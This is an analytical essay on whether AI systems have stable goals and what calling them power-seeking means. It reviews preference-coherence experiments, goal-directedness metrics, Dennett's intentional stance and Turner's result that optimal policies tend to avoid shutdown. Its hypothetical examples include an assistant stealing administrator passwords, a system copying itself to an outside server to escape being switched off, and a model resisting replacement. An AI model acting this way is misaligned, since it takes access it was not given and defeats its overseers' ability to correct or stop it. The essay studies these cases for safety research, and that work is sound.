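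The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed the kind of cycle that drives a money pump. These models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the preferences were unwelcome. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

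These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's answers are random. They are weaker evidence about Completeness, the axiom at the centre of Thornley's objection. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report that it has no preference, so a gap in its preferences can look like a ranking.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o's comparisons between countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again valued some nationalities above others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison, and the ranking disappeared.

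One could reply that training has taught GPT-4o to give the respectable answer whenever it is available, and that forced choices reveal its underlying preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences if asked directly. Both accounts fit the data. The experiment does show that a small change of format determines whether the ranking appears at all. It cannot distinguish indifference from a gap in the model's preferences. That would take a further question, such as whether the model still has no preference when one country's total rises from ten lives to eleven.

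The order of the options also affects models' answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on collections of opinions and then measured how far their values had moved. In most cases, reversing the order of the answers reversed the direction of the measured change, apparently because the models had learned to favour particular labels. Other instruction-tuned models in the study were also sensitive to the order. Mazeika and colleagues guarded against this by asking each question in both orders, but a model that always answers "A" then ends up at 50 per cent for every pair, so its habit of choosing one label is easily mistaken for indifference between the options.

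Models also give inconsistent answers about prices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked what that person would pay. A model might estimate that the person would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and then say that a price difference of $40, rather than $100, would make the person indifferent between them. The study found large and persistent mismatches of this kind, which no single utility function could reproduce. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about their own.

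### Whether the preferences affect the work

A preference ranking that appears only in a system's questionnaire answers and never guides its behavior would not count as a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for a link between stated preferences and behavior in seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

They first confirmed that the preferences were orderly. A utility function fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the others on average. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations as competition entries, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked that outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without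 being told which prompt had produced which.

The entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the model to make an effort, the resulting entry won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. The models were also affected by what the sponsor would fund, since entries that would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against entries with no sponsor.

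Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that its preferences motivate it elsewhere. That is a fair conclusion about the quality of its writing, but a model might still act on its preferences where it controls the outcome directly, such as when it chooses which of two projects to fund. It may also not believe that an essay competition will save anyone's life. Still, the experiment shows that the strong reading can't simply be inferred from the questionnaire results, because a model can rank outcomes consistently without that ranking affecting how it does a different task.

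### Keeping to a task

Within-task persistence is hard to measure, because an agent may fail from lack of ability and not from lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They compared how well a model did on a task with how well it would have done had it used all its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

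One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong heights. Suppose that choosing at random yields 15 cm on average, that the model measures well enough to reach 18 cm, and that it actually reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its measuring ability allows.

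Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They first tested each model on the parts of a task separately to find out what it could do, then looked at how fully it used those abilities on the whole task. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they stopped measuring too soon. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding the heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it took only one per block and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

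The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, including one in which the tower kept falling down and the model could give up or rebuild it. How hard a model tries may therefore be a fairly stable trait, but that trait is not a goal, just as an employee's diligence is not a goal. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how hard models pursued what the prompt asked for. A model that stopped early because training had taught it to be brief would score lower, even if it pursued brevity very consistently.

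Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested one OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, on navigating simulated grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid did not significantly change the model's performance, so it was not relying on a habit such as always moving up and to the right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

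With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them had a useless key on it, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time. It probably did so because keys look like the sort of thing one collects, though an observer who saw only these runs might say that getting keys was its goal.

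These tasks are small, and more recent models can handle much longer ones. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. METR measures length by how long a skilled human would need to do the task. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two most goal-directed models in the block-stacking study, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours.

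In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered these numbers for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon also measures success, which depends on knowledge and skill as well as persistence. Still, an agent that regularly finishes a day's work must keep to its aim fairly well, or at least keep returning to it, as Soares argued.

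Models can become less coherent while the industry pushes this number up, though one commenter on the "Hot Mess" critique asked how anyone could think that was happening. An agent might complete half of its 16-hour tasks and fail at the rest in a different way each time.

### The same goals in different roles

These studies test unity across contexts least directly, though it matters most to the strong reading. Khan and colleagues did vary the role, asking five models to respond as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The models chose between versions of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. The role made a significant difference on three of the six cultural dimensions. On those three, the standard deviation of the roles' average ratings was about 0.3 to 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

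The researchers chose these roles because they thought none of them should change anyone's view of what makes a good letter. That assumption may be wrong, since an applicant and an employer want different things from a letter, and a person playing both roles might also answer differently in each. In any case, a preference about cover letters is very different from a goal that a model would pursue with tools.

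The competition experiment by Zhou and Ackerman comes closer, because it tests whether a preference shown in one kind of task affects the quality of work in another, and finds no effect. Neither experiment tracks a goal through a long conversation, tests whether an agent's goal persists from one deployment to the next, or gives one model two tasks with opposite aims.

### What this means for the two readings

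On the strong reading, nobody could yet confidently apply "power-seeking" to these models. Their most orderly preferences can disappear when a neutral answer is available, and the models did not do better work when the reward was something they had ranked highly. This supports the third step of the charge in its cautious form, that nobody has shown such systems to have stable, unified goals. It does not show that they lack such goals. The scatter in their errors adds little evidence either way, because an agent with one stable goal can still make many different mistakes.

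The weak reading requires much less coherence, and the experiments on tasks provide some evidence of it. A model that fetches a key to open a locked door, then uses it to get where it was told to go, appears to be planning on that occasion. Longer time horizons make it more plausible that agents could carry out plans in which gaining access or resources takes many steps. None of this shows that they would make such plans unprompted, since the researchers supplied the goal in these tests.

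The useless key also shows why applying the weak reading to a single incident is risky. Fetching the key looked the same whether or not there was a door, so Arghal and colleagues had to remove the door to see that usefulness was not the whole explanation. An engineer who finds an agent collecting passwords could run a similar check by giving it a task that no password would help with and seeing whether it still collects them.

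## Ascribing power-seeking as a way of predicting a system

An engineer can run checks like this on an agent's behaviour, but she cannot look inside the agent to find its goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that nobody needs to look inside, even with people. On his account, a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had them. If he is right, a system could seek power without containing anything that looks like a goal. But this standard may be so easy to meet that almost everything counts as seeking something, and several researchers have tried to make it precise enough to exclude systems that shouldn't count.

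### Three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We take the physical stance when we work from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as an astronomer does with a comet. We take the design stance when we rely on what the thing is for. *Would the Trees Dim the Lights?* (2023) gives the example of a driver who knows that pressing the brake pedal will slow the car, whether or not she knows how the brakes work. We take the intentional stance when we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it should believe and want in its position, then predict that it will do whatever would best achieve what it wants.

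Someone playing against a chess computer cannot calculate the currents in its circuits and may not understand its program. But if she supposes that it wants to win and knows the rules, she can rule out most of its legal moves. In a passage quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), Dennett dismissed doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires. His definition required only that people could explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing them to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is.

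Dennett claimed more than this in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns". He held that a pattern exists in data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. His main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. A "glider" is a five-cell shape that moves diagonally across the grid. The rule doesn't mention gliders, and different cells make up the glider from one moment to the next. Yet someone who tracks gliders can predict the grid with far less calculation, if she accepts some mistakes when gliders collide with other things.

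Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are real patterns in what a person does, and that there need not be a separate part of the brain for each. *The relevance of ontological commitments* (2014) takes his view to be that successful prediction is what justifies saying that goals exist. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in one person's behaviour, each with its own rate of error, and that there might be no deeper fact to settle which observer was right.

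Dennett, like Belrose and Pope, rejects goal realism. But he thinks a goal is more than a convenient label, because an observer who ignores it will make worse predictions or need much more work to make good ones.

### What "this system seeks power" would mean

On this account, "this system seeks power" means that treating the system as wanting power, or something power would help it get, predicts its behaviour better than rival descriptions. Those might attribute the behaviour to a fixed habit, a response to some trigger, or chance. The claim must also specify a range of situations, since a description can predict well in one range and badly in another.

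The hypothetical office assistant looked for an administrator's password in 2 per cent of its deployments. One description of this behaviour is that the assistant seeks access. A rival description is that a certain error message makes it search the same three folders. Both predict the same behaviour as long as the password is in one of those folders. If the engineers move the password to a colleague's calendar and leave a note saying so, the first description predicts that the assistant will read the note and open the calendar, while the second predicts that it will search the three folders and stop.

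Carlsmith's "close enough" standard also appeals to prediction, but he wants something like planning to be going on, whereas Dennett requires no particular process.

Carlsmith's definition includes a clause about faulty objectives. On Dennett's account, we could call objectives faulty if the desires that best predict the system's behaviour are not the ones its designers wanted it to have. This reading helps with the reductionist's difficulty that a summary of behaviour cannot cause the behaviour, although some people will feel that it replaces a claim about causes with one about predictions.

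The intentional stance assumes some coherence, because it treats the system as roughly rational. If a system's choices made no sense together, attributing desires to it would not help anyone predict what it would do. But the choices have to make sense together only over the range the observer is predicting. For example, an observer can treat a chatbot as wanting to win the landlord's case this morning and the tenant's this afternoon.

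### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation, leaving out the design stance for simplicity. They call a system a device when an observer describes it by which outputs follow which inputs. They call it an agent when she describes it by a goal and assumes that it usually takes the best action for reaching that goal. She begins with even odds between the two, and then Bayes' rule gives

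P(agent | behaviour) = *M*g / (*M*g + *M*d),

where *M*g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the candidate agents, and *M*d is the same average for devices.

They tested this on a triangle that moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device description gave a move for each combination of what was in front of the triangle and which way it had last moved. About 10^14 such descriptions were possible. In an agent description, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to the triangle's path, so lower numbers are better.

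| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another (goal must stay fixed) | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path (goal may change) | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
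| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, slightly |

In the second row, the path is about 940 times more probable under the agent description than under the device description. The third row shows that a system can pursue a goal clumsily and still count as an agent.

The triangle that changed direction is especially relevant to the dispute about coherence. If an observer assumes that the triangle has one fixed goal, she has to conclude that it is a device. If she allows the goal to change occasionally, treating the triangle as an agent predicts its path far better than any device description. So a system without a stable goal can still be an agent by this test. But Orseau and colleagues penalize each change of goal, and their method works only if changes are rare, because an observer who could propose a new goal at every step could fit any path and would predict nothing.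 This is a good reason to require some stability, but only as much as prediction needs.

The test can also count a system that does not plan as an agent. AlphaGo includes a network that plays Go well without searching through possible moves. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. Carlsmith's definition might exclude the network because it does not plan.

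### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer predicts a system by supposing that it pursues a given utility function *U* than by guessing at random:

MEG(π) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

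Here π is the system's policy (its actual way of choosing), *d* is what it chooses, *s* is the information it has when it chooses, and *n* is the number of options. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The observer must take her predictions π* from a restricted set, which contains, for each level of success a system could have at *U*, the policies that reach that level and are otherwise as random as possible. So she may suppose that the system pursues *U* well or badly, but she may not improve her predictions by assuming it has other habits.

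Suppose an agent can take broad or narrow permissions at the start of each job, and takes the broad ones 90 per cent of the time. To score it for wanting access, let *U* be +1 when it takes broad permissions and −1 when it takes narrow ones.

1. An observer who guesses at random gives each option a probability of ½, which scores log₂ ½ = −1 bit per choice.
2. The allowed predictions give broad permissions a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β says how reliably the agent pursues *U*. The best fit is β = ln 3, or about 1.1, which makes this probability 0.9.
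3. Those predictions score 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47 bits per choice.
4. The difference is about 0.53 bits per choice.

The highest possible score for a choice between two options is 1 bit. If the agent takes broad permissions in nine of its first ten jobs, that record is about 40 times more probable if we suppose the agent wants access than if we simply guess. MacDermott and colleagues give a similar example, in which a mouse moves towards cheese 80 per cent of the time. They use natural logarithms, so their answer of 0.19 is equal to about 0.28 bits.

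However, beating random guessing is only weak evidence that the agent wants access. Perhaps the menu always lists the broad permissions first, and the agent habitually clicks the first item. It would still score 0.53 bits for wanting access. If the engineers shuffled the menu and the agent kept its habit, it would get broad permissions half the time and its score would fall to 0. So anyone who uses the score to support a claim about power-seeking needs to vary the features that usually accompany power, such as position in the menu.

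A single score can also miss a goal that depends on context. Suppose an agent does equal numbers of bookkeeping and customer-service jobs, and takes broad permissions in 90 per cent of the bookkeeping jobs and narrow ones in 90 per cent of the customer-service jobs. It scores 0 if *U* can depend only on access, but 0.53 bits if *U* can also depend on the type of job. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an observer has to include the instruction among the variables to measure how goal-directed an instruction-following system is. The score therefore does not require a system to have the same goal in every context, but the observer has to know which contexts to separate.

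A system that avoids an outcome also gets the same score as one that pursues it. The office assistant leaves passwords alone in 98 per cent of its deployments, so it would score about 0.86 bits per deployment with respect to access, nearly all of it for avoidance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than random at *U*. The assistant's score would then be negative, which is correct on average, but one still couldn't tell from it that the assistant commits 200 thefts a month. If *U* could also depend on the error message, and that message always triggered a theft, the assistant would score the full 1 bit for seeking access when the message appears and avoiding it otherwise.

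MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect its target only through some intermediate variable, it will score at least as high for that variable as for the target. For example, if an agent can affect a research project only by winning money for it, its behaviour will be at least as good evidence that it wants money as that it wants the project to succeed. A high score for power therefore doesn't show that a system values power for its own sake. Carlsmith's argument requires only that the system pursues power as a means, so this ambiguity matters less for his forecast than for finding out what the system ultimately wants.

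One small experiment measured the goal-directedness of agents heading for a goal at the edge of a cliff. Widening the goal from one square to four cut the best policy's score from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies could reach the wider goal without aiming at it. Similarly, if most ways of doing a job bring in money or access, the fact that a system ends up with them is little evidence that it wants them.

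The method has so far been practical only in small worlds like this one. To compute the score, researchers have to run many policies in the same environment, which may take too much computation for a large system. The score also describes only the situations in which they measure it. A system that never had a useful opportunity to gain power during the tests may score very differently once it has one.

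### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its way of choosing if its actions had different effects and it had a chance to learn this. The paper objects that a method based only on what a system actually does might count a rock exactly the right size to block a pipe as an agent trying to stop the water. The paper's definition excludes the rock, because the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

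One of their examples is a mouse that can go left or right, with a 90 per cent chance that the cheese is on the right. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse can learn this from repeated trials, it starts going left. This shows that the location of the cheese was part of the reason for the mouse's choice. With enough such experiments, their algorithm can identify which variables in a causal model are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

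To test for power-seeking, the engineers could tell the office assistant that administrator passwords no longer open locked folders and that it now has to ask the manager for access. If it was looking for passwords because they gave it access, it should stop looking for them and write to the manager. If it keeps looking, it probably has a habit of collecting passwords, like the model that kept collecting a useless key.

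The test is fairly strict. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an ordinary thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. Kenton and colleagues say the same is generally true of a policy that has finished training. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy does not adapt. A language model with fixed weights may be an exception, because it can read that the passwords have stopped working and change its plan within one conversation.

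Considering how a system was trained can reveal influence that is hard to see in the finished system. A system that recommends articles may get more clicks if it makes its users' opinions more extreme. Designers might try to prevent this by rewarding it for clicks predicted from a model of each user's original opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may fail if the designers built the user model from past data about how people responded to recommendations. If recommendations changed people's opinions in a different way, the user model would then be different, and so would the system's choices. The system could therefore count as influencing people in a goal-directed way even though its designers had tried to remove its incentive to do so.

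Ascribing power-seeking in this way doesn't require a system to have one set of goals across all contexts. Kenton and colleagues contrast their definition with a much stronger one from the researcher Richard Ngo, under which a goal-directed system also has properties such as self-awareness, coherence and flexibility.

MacDermott, who worked on both papers, later criticised the earlier definition with his co-authors. Its algorithm needs someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", and two versions of essentially the same causal model can get different answers depending on the labels. The definition also gives only a yes or no. But they admit that their own score may not carry over to new situations, and suggest that measuring it under deliberate changes to the environment might fix this. Combining the two methods seems better for predicting power-seeking than using either alone, because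 a forecaster wants to know how strongly a system pursues access and whether it would still do so if conditions changed.

### Thermostats and other easy cases

Critics of the intentional stance often complain that it makes a thermostat an agent. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. A defender of Dennett can accept that the thermostat has a goal in a very thin sense and still set a much higher standard for seeking power. The thermostat doesn't meet that standard, because supposing that it wants to control more than the room's temperature doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

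A more serious difficulty is that many goals fit the same behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe a system by the environment it supposedly believes it is in and a signal for success in that environment. A description fits if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. They prove that every system has at least one description that fits, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a behaviour is the only best one for some description exactly when it is deterministic.

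The proof for systems without randomness uses a trick like the one Shah used for the twitching robot. The observer supposes that the system believes it will lose all chance of success if it does anything other than what it actually does. McGregor and colleagues expect that such descriptions would rarely if ever be useful, but their framework does not yet have a way to rank better descriptions above them. So the fact that a system can be described in terms of goals and beliefs cannot show that it is an agent.

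The problem arises with less contrived descriptions too. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, an agent needs to succeed only once, and there is a 90 per cent chance that its first move already did, but the agent cannot tell. Action A would succeed again if the first move worked, but only action B would succeed if it failed. The best choice is B, because a second success is worth nothing. One observer might say the agent believes its first move failed, while another might say it thinks the move probably succeeded and is making sure. Both descriptions fit everything the agent does. Similarly, an AI system that keeps gathering access after it has finished a task might want access for its own sake, or it might be guarding against a mistake.

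An observer can predict some power-seeking without knowing exactly what an agent wants. An agent that takes every permission on offer might want permissions, or want to finish its jobs quickly, or want to please a grader who rewards thoroughness. All three explanations predict that it will take the next permission if doing so has no drawback. The predictions differ when permissions slow the job down or the grader starts to penalise taking them. The observer can therefore say that the agent wants either power or something that power helps it get, without knowing which. But she has to narrow down the possibilities before she can predict how much it would give up for power.

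To narrow down the possible goals, the observer needs to know beforehand which ones are likely. People can predict a burglar because they know what burglars want, and they can predict a thermostat because they know what people buy thermostats for. They may have no such knowledge about a new kind of neural network. The formal methods don't remove this difficulty. Orseau and colleagues gave their observer a list of four balloons as possible goals, so if the triangle's goal had been an unmarked square, she could not have found out. MacDermott and colleagues can search a large class of utility functions, but they warn that a system may get a misleadingly low score if it is pursuing something the observer did not think to measure.

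Instrumental convergence leads her to expect certain means, but she still has to find out whether this system has ends that make power worth seeking, and she can't learn that by calling it an agent.

### Frames of reference

Another objection is that these judgements depend on choices the observer makes before looking at any behaviour. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take four conditions for agency from earlier work: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition holds only relative to a "reference frame", a set of prior decisions about what to count.

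For the boundary, they use the example of a person holding a stick. An observer could treat the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For goals, they imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. One could say that doing so is its goal. They also cite the standard result, from research on inferring rewards from behaviour, that any behaviour is consistent with a reward function that gives zero to everything. So an observer needs some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.

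Whether a system counts as seeking power can depend on which parts of it an analyst treats as the agent. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system with two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts their rewards. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent might conclude that nothing in the system was trying to influence the world, while one who treated both parts together as the agent would find that the system had a reason to influence it. The same choice comes up when people ask whether a language model or the character it plays is seeking power.

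In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach a similar conclusion by criticising the MEG score. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They see no general way to separate a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. They also point out that the method considers only one agent at a time, with no others around it. If one mouse sees another moving away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Testers might face the same problem with a system that knows they are testing it.

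Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is less convincing. They say the definition is too permissive because, in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is then also the highest possible score. That is true, but the score measures evidence, and a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

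Abel and colleagues describe the observer's choices as arbitrary, but they also suggest that she could choose between frames by their predictive power. This would be close to Dennett's view. An observer may draw the boundary around the office assistant, around the assistant and its shared folder, or around all 10,000 deployments, but some of these boundaries will let her predict next month's thefts better than others. Their argument does not show that every frame is equally good, and they say they have not yet formally proved their main claim.

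### Criteria that look inside

Some philosophers require more than successful prediction before they ascribe beliefs and desires to a system. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, or whether such talk is only an elaborate metaphor. They consider separately whether the models have internal representations and whether they have robust dispositions to act. A model with both would have beliefs and desires, but representations alone would not be enough.

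These criteria exclude some cases that Dennett's account might allow. Under these criteria, a program that reliably gained access to computers but represented nothing about access would not want access, even if people could predict its behavior by pretending that it did. A model that accurately represented what an administrator's password was for, but never acted on that information, would not want the password either.

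The robustness requirement again raises the question of coherence. Suppose a model takes steps to avoid replacement under one prompt but helps with its replacement under another. If a robust disposition must survive any change of prompt, this model has no desire to avoid replacement, and the criterion leads to something like the strong reading. If the disposition must survive only changes in the obstacles the model meets under one prompt, the model may have this desire for the length of a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein give AI safety as one reason to care about these questions, and the second interpretation seems more useful for safety because a model can do damage within one conversation.

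*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, systems built around a language model that store information such as plans and memories as text, can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical theories. These include Jerry Fodor's theory, which requires internal representations that play the right roles, and a theory that requires only the right dispositions. The paper allows that one theory might exclude language agents because their internal structure is so different from that of humans. So realism about desires does not automatically count against ascribing them to AI systems. It also gives the engineer another kind of evidence to look for, since she may be able to find the representation or read the text in which the system stores its plan.

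### Whether the danger is relative too

Even if "this system seeks power" is true only relative to a stance or a frame, it does not follow that the danger is relative too. A passenger on a train is motionless relative to her seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the platform, but if the train hits the buffers, she is hurt whichever frame we use to describe her motion.

Similarly, observers who disagree about whether the grid system wants to survive or is only carrying out a learned routine can agree about whether it has copied itself to an outside server and whether engineers can still switch it off. Someone who took the physical stance, and had an impossible amount of time and computing power, could predict the copying without mentioning goals.

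The choice of description still affects what people do next. Engineers who think the copying is a fixed routine may block only that server. If they think the system will look for another way out, they will also watch the other servers. At most one of these expectations about what happens after the block will be right, so the descriptions can conflict even if neither refers to a part of the system.

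How well a description predicts a system's behavior also does not determine how dangerous the system is. The easiest way to predict a weak agent in a sealed test may be to suppose that it wants more computing power, even if it cannot get any outside the test. Meanwhile, firms might hand so many decisions to an automatic trading program that nobody could safely turn it off, even though supposing that the program wanted control would not have helped predict its behavior.

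## Defining power-seeking by options gained

Some researchers define power-seeking by what an action leads to, regardless of why the system took it. On this definition, an action seeks power if it takes the system to a position from which it could do more. A traveller who boards the wrong train and ends up at a major junction has sought power in this sense, because she can now reach more towns. The definition makes room for cases like a trading program that has gained control over people because nobody can safely turn it off, even if it never had that goal. Carlsmith suggests in passing "options-seeking" as a less misleading name. That name suits this approach better than it suits his own definition, which requires active efforts.

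Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) worked out the best-known version of this definition in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to show that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of many environments and doesn't depend on any human-like drive. Some people had suspected that talk of power-hungry machines only projected human instincts onto software.

### States, policies and rewards

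They used Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent making a series of choices. The model has a set of states and a set of actions. Each action takes the agent to a new state, sometimes by chance, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

A reward function *R* gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more discounted reward on average.

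A hypothetical robot stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to a cupboard, where the robot switches off for good. The right door leads to a hall with three workshops, and the robot must enter one of them and stay there. This description covers all the robot's choices but leaves out its reward function, so it doesn't specify what the robot is for.

### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state *s* by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

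POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ *V*(*s*, γ, *R*) − *R*(*s*) ].

*V*(*s*, γ, *R*) is the total discounted reward an optimal agent would collect, starting from *s*, if its reward function were *R*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution the analyst chooses. The fraction at the front turns a total over future steps into a rate per step.

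Suppose the analyst draws a reward for the cupboard and for each workshop, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the cupboard, the robot collects the cupboard's reward forever, whatever it does. That reward is ½ on average, so the cupboard's POWER is ½. In the hall, an optimal robot picks the workshop with the highest reward. The highest of three uniform draws is ¾ on average, so the hall's POWER is ¾.

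By their definition, one action seeks more power than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. Going right therefore seeks more power than going left, even if the robot went right because it had a bent wheel.

### What most reward functions favour

The definition doesn't predict which door the robot will choose. For that, Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

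Suppose the robot cares only about its average reward in the long run, so the moment it spends in the hall doesn't matter. Going left is then optimal only if the cupboard has the highest of the four rewards, which happens in a quarter of draws. Going right is optimal in the other three quarters. (This fraction equals the hall's POWER because the draws are uniform. With other distributions the two numbers can differ.)

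The argument also works without uniform draws. Take any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. There are 24 ways to assign them to the cupboard and the workshops. The cupboard gets the 0.9 in 6 of them, and in the other 18 a workshop gets it, so going right is optimal. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function.

Their main theorem covers a much wider class of environments and concerns long-run outcomes, which record how often the agent visits each state over unlimited time. Suppose that one set of outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping some state labels would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. Suppose also that neither set shares any states with the other outcomes worth considering. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the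 smaller one. The theorem doesn't establish how large any difference is.

The most discussed application is shutdown, which many models represent as a state the agent can never leave. Shutdown is then only one outcome among many. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by the ghosts stays in a "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of outcomes. For most reward functions, the optimal policy therefore avoids immediate capture, even if the rewards are nothing like the game's real score.

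Seeking more POWER is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which it is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average over reward functions. If one reward function in ten gains 100 from a detour and the other nine each lose 1, the detour raises the average by 9.1 but is worth taking for only one in ten.

### Where goals remain

The definition leaves open what the system wants, but it still relies on goals. POWER is an average over goals the robot might have had, so it depends on which goals the analyst includes. If every included goal gives the cupboard a reward of 1 and the workshops 0, the cupboard has a POWER of 1 and the hall has a POWER of 0, so going left is the power-seeking action. Turner and colleagues make the same point about their own example.

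These goals are hypothetical, so the analyst can use them without assuming that the robot has any goals. Similarly, a locksmith can say that a master key is more useful than an ordinary key without knowing who will carry it. But the analyst must still decide which goals to count.

The prediction about behaviour assumes more, because it applies only to systems that act as though they were maximising some reward function, which is a form of preference coherence. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, even when they outperform humans. They also attach rewards to states, which excludes the kind of tailored function that Rohin Shah, one of the paper's co-authors, used to show that even a twitching robot maximises something.

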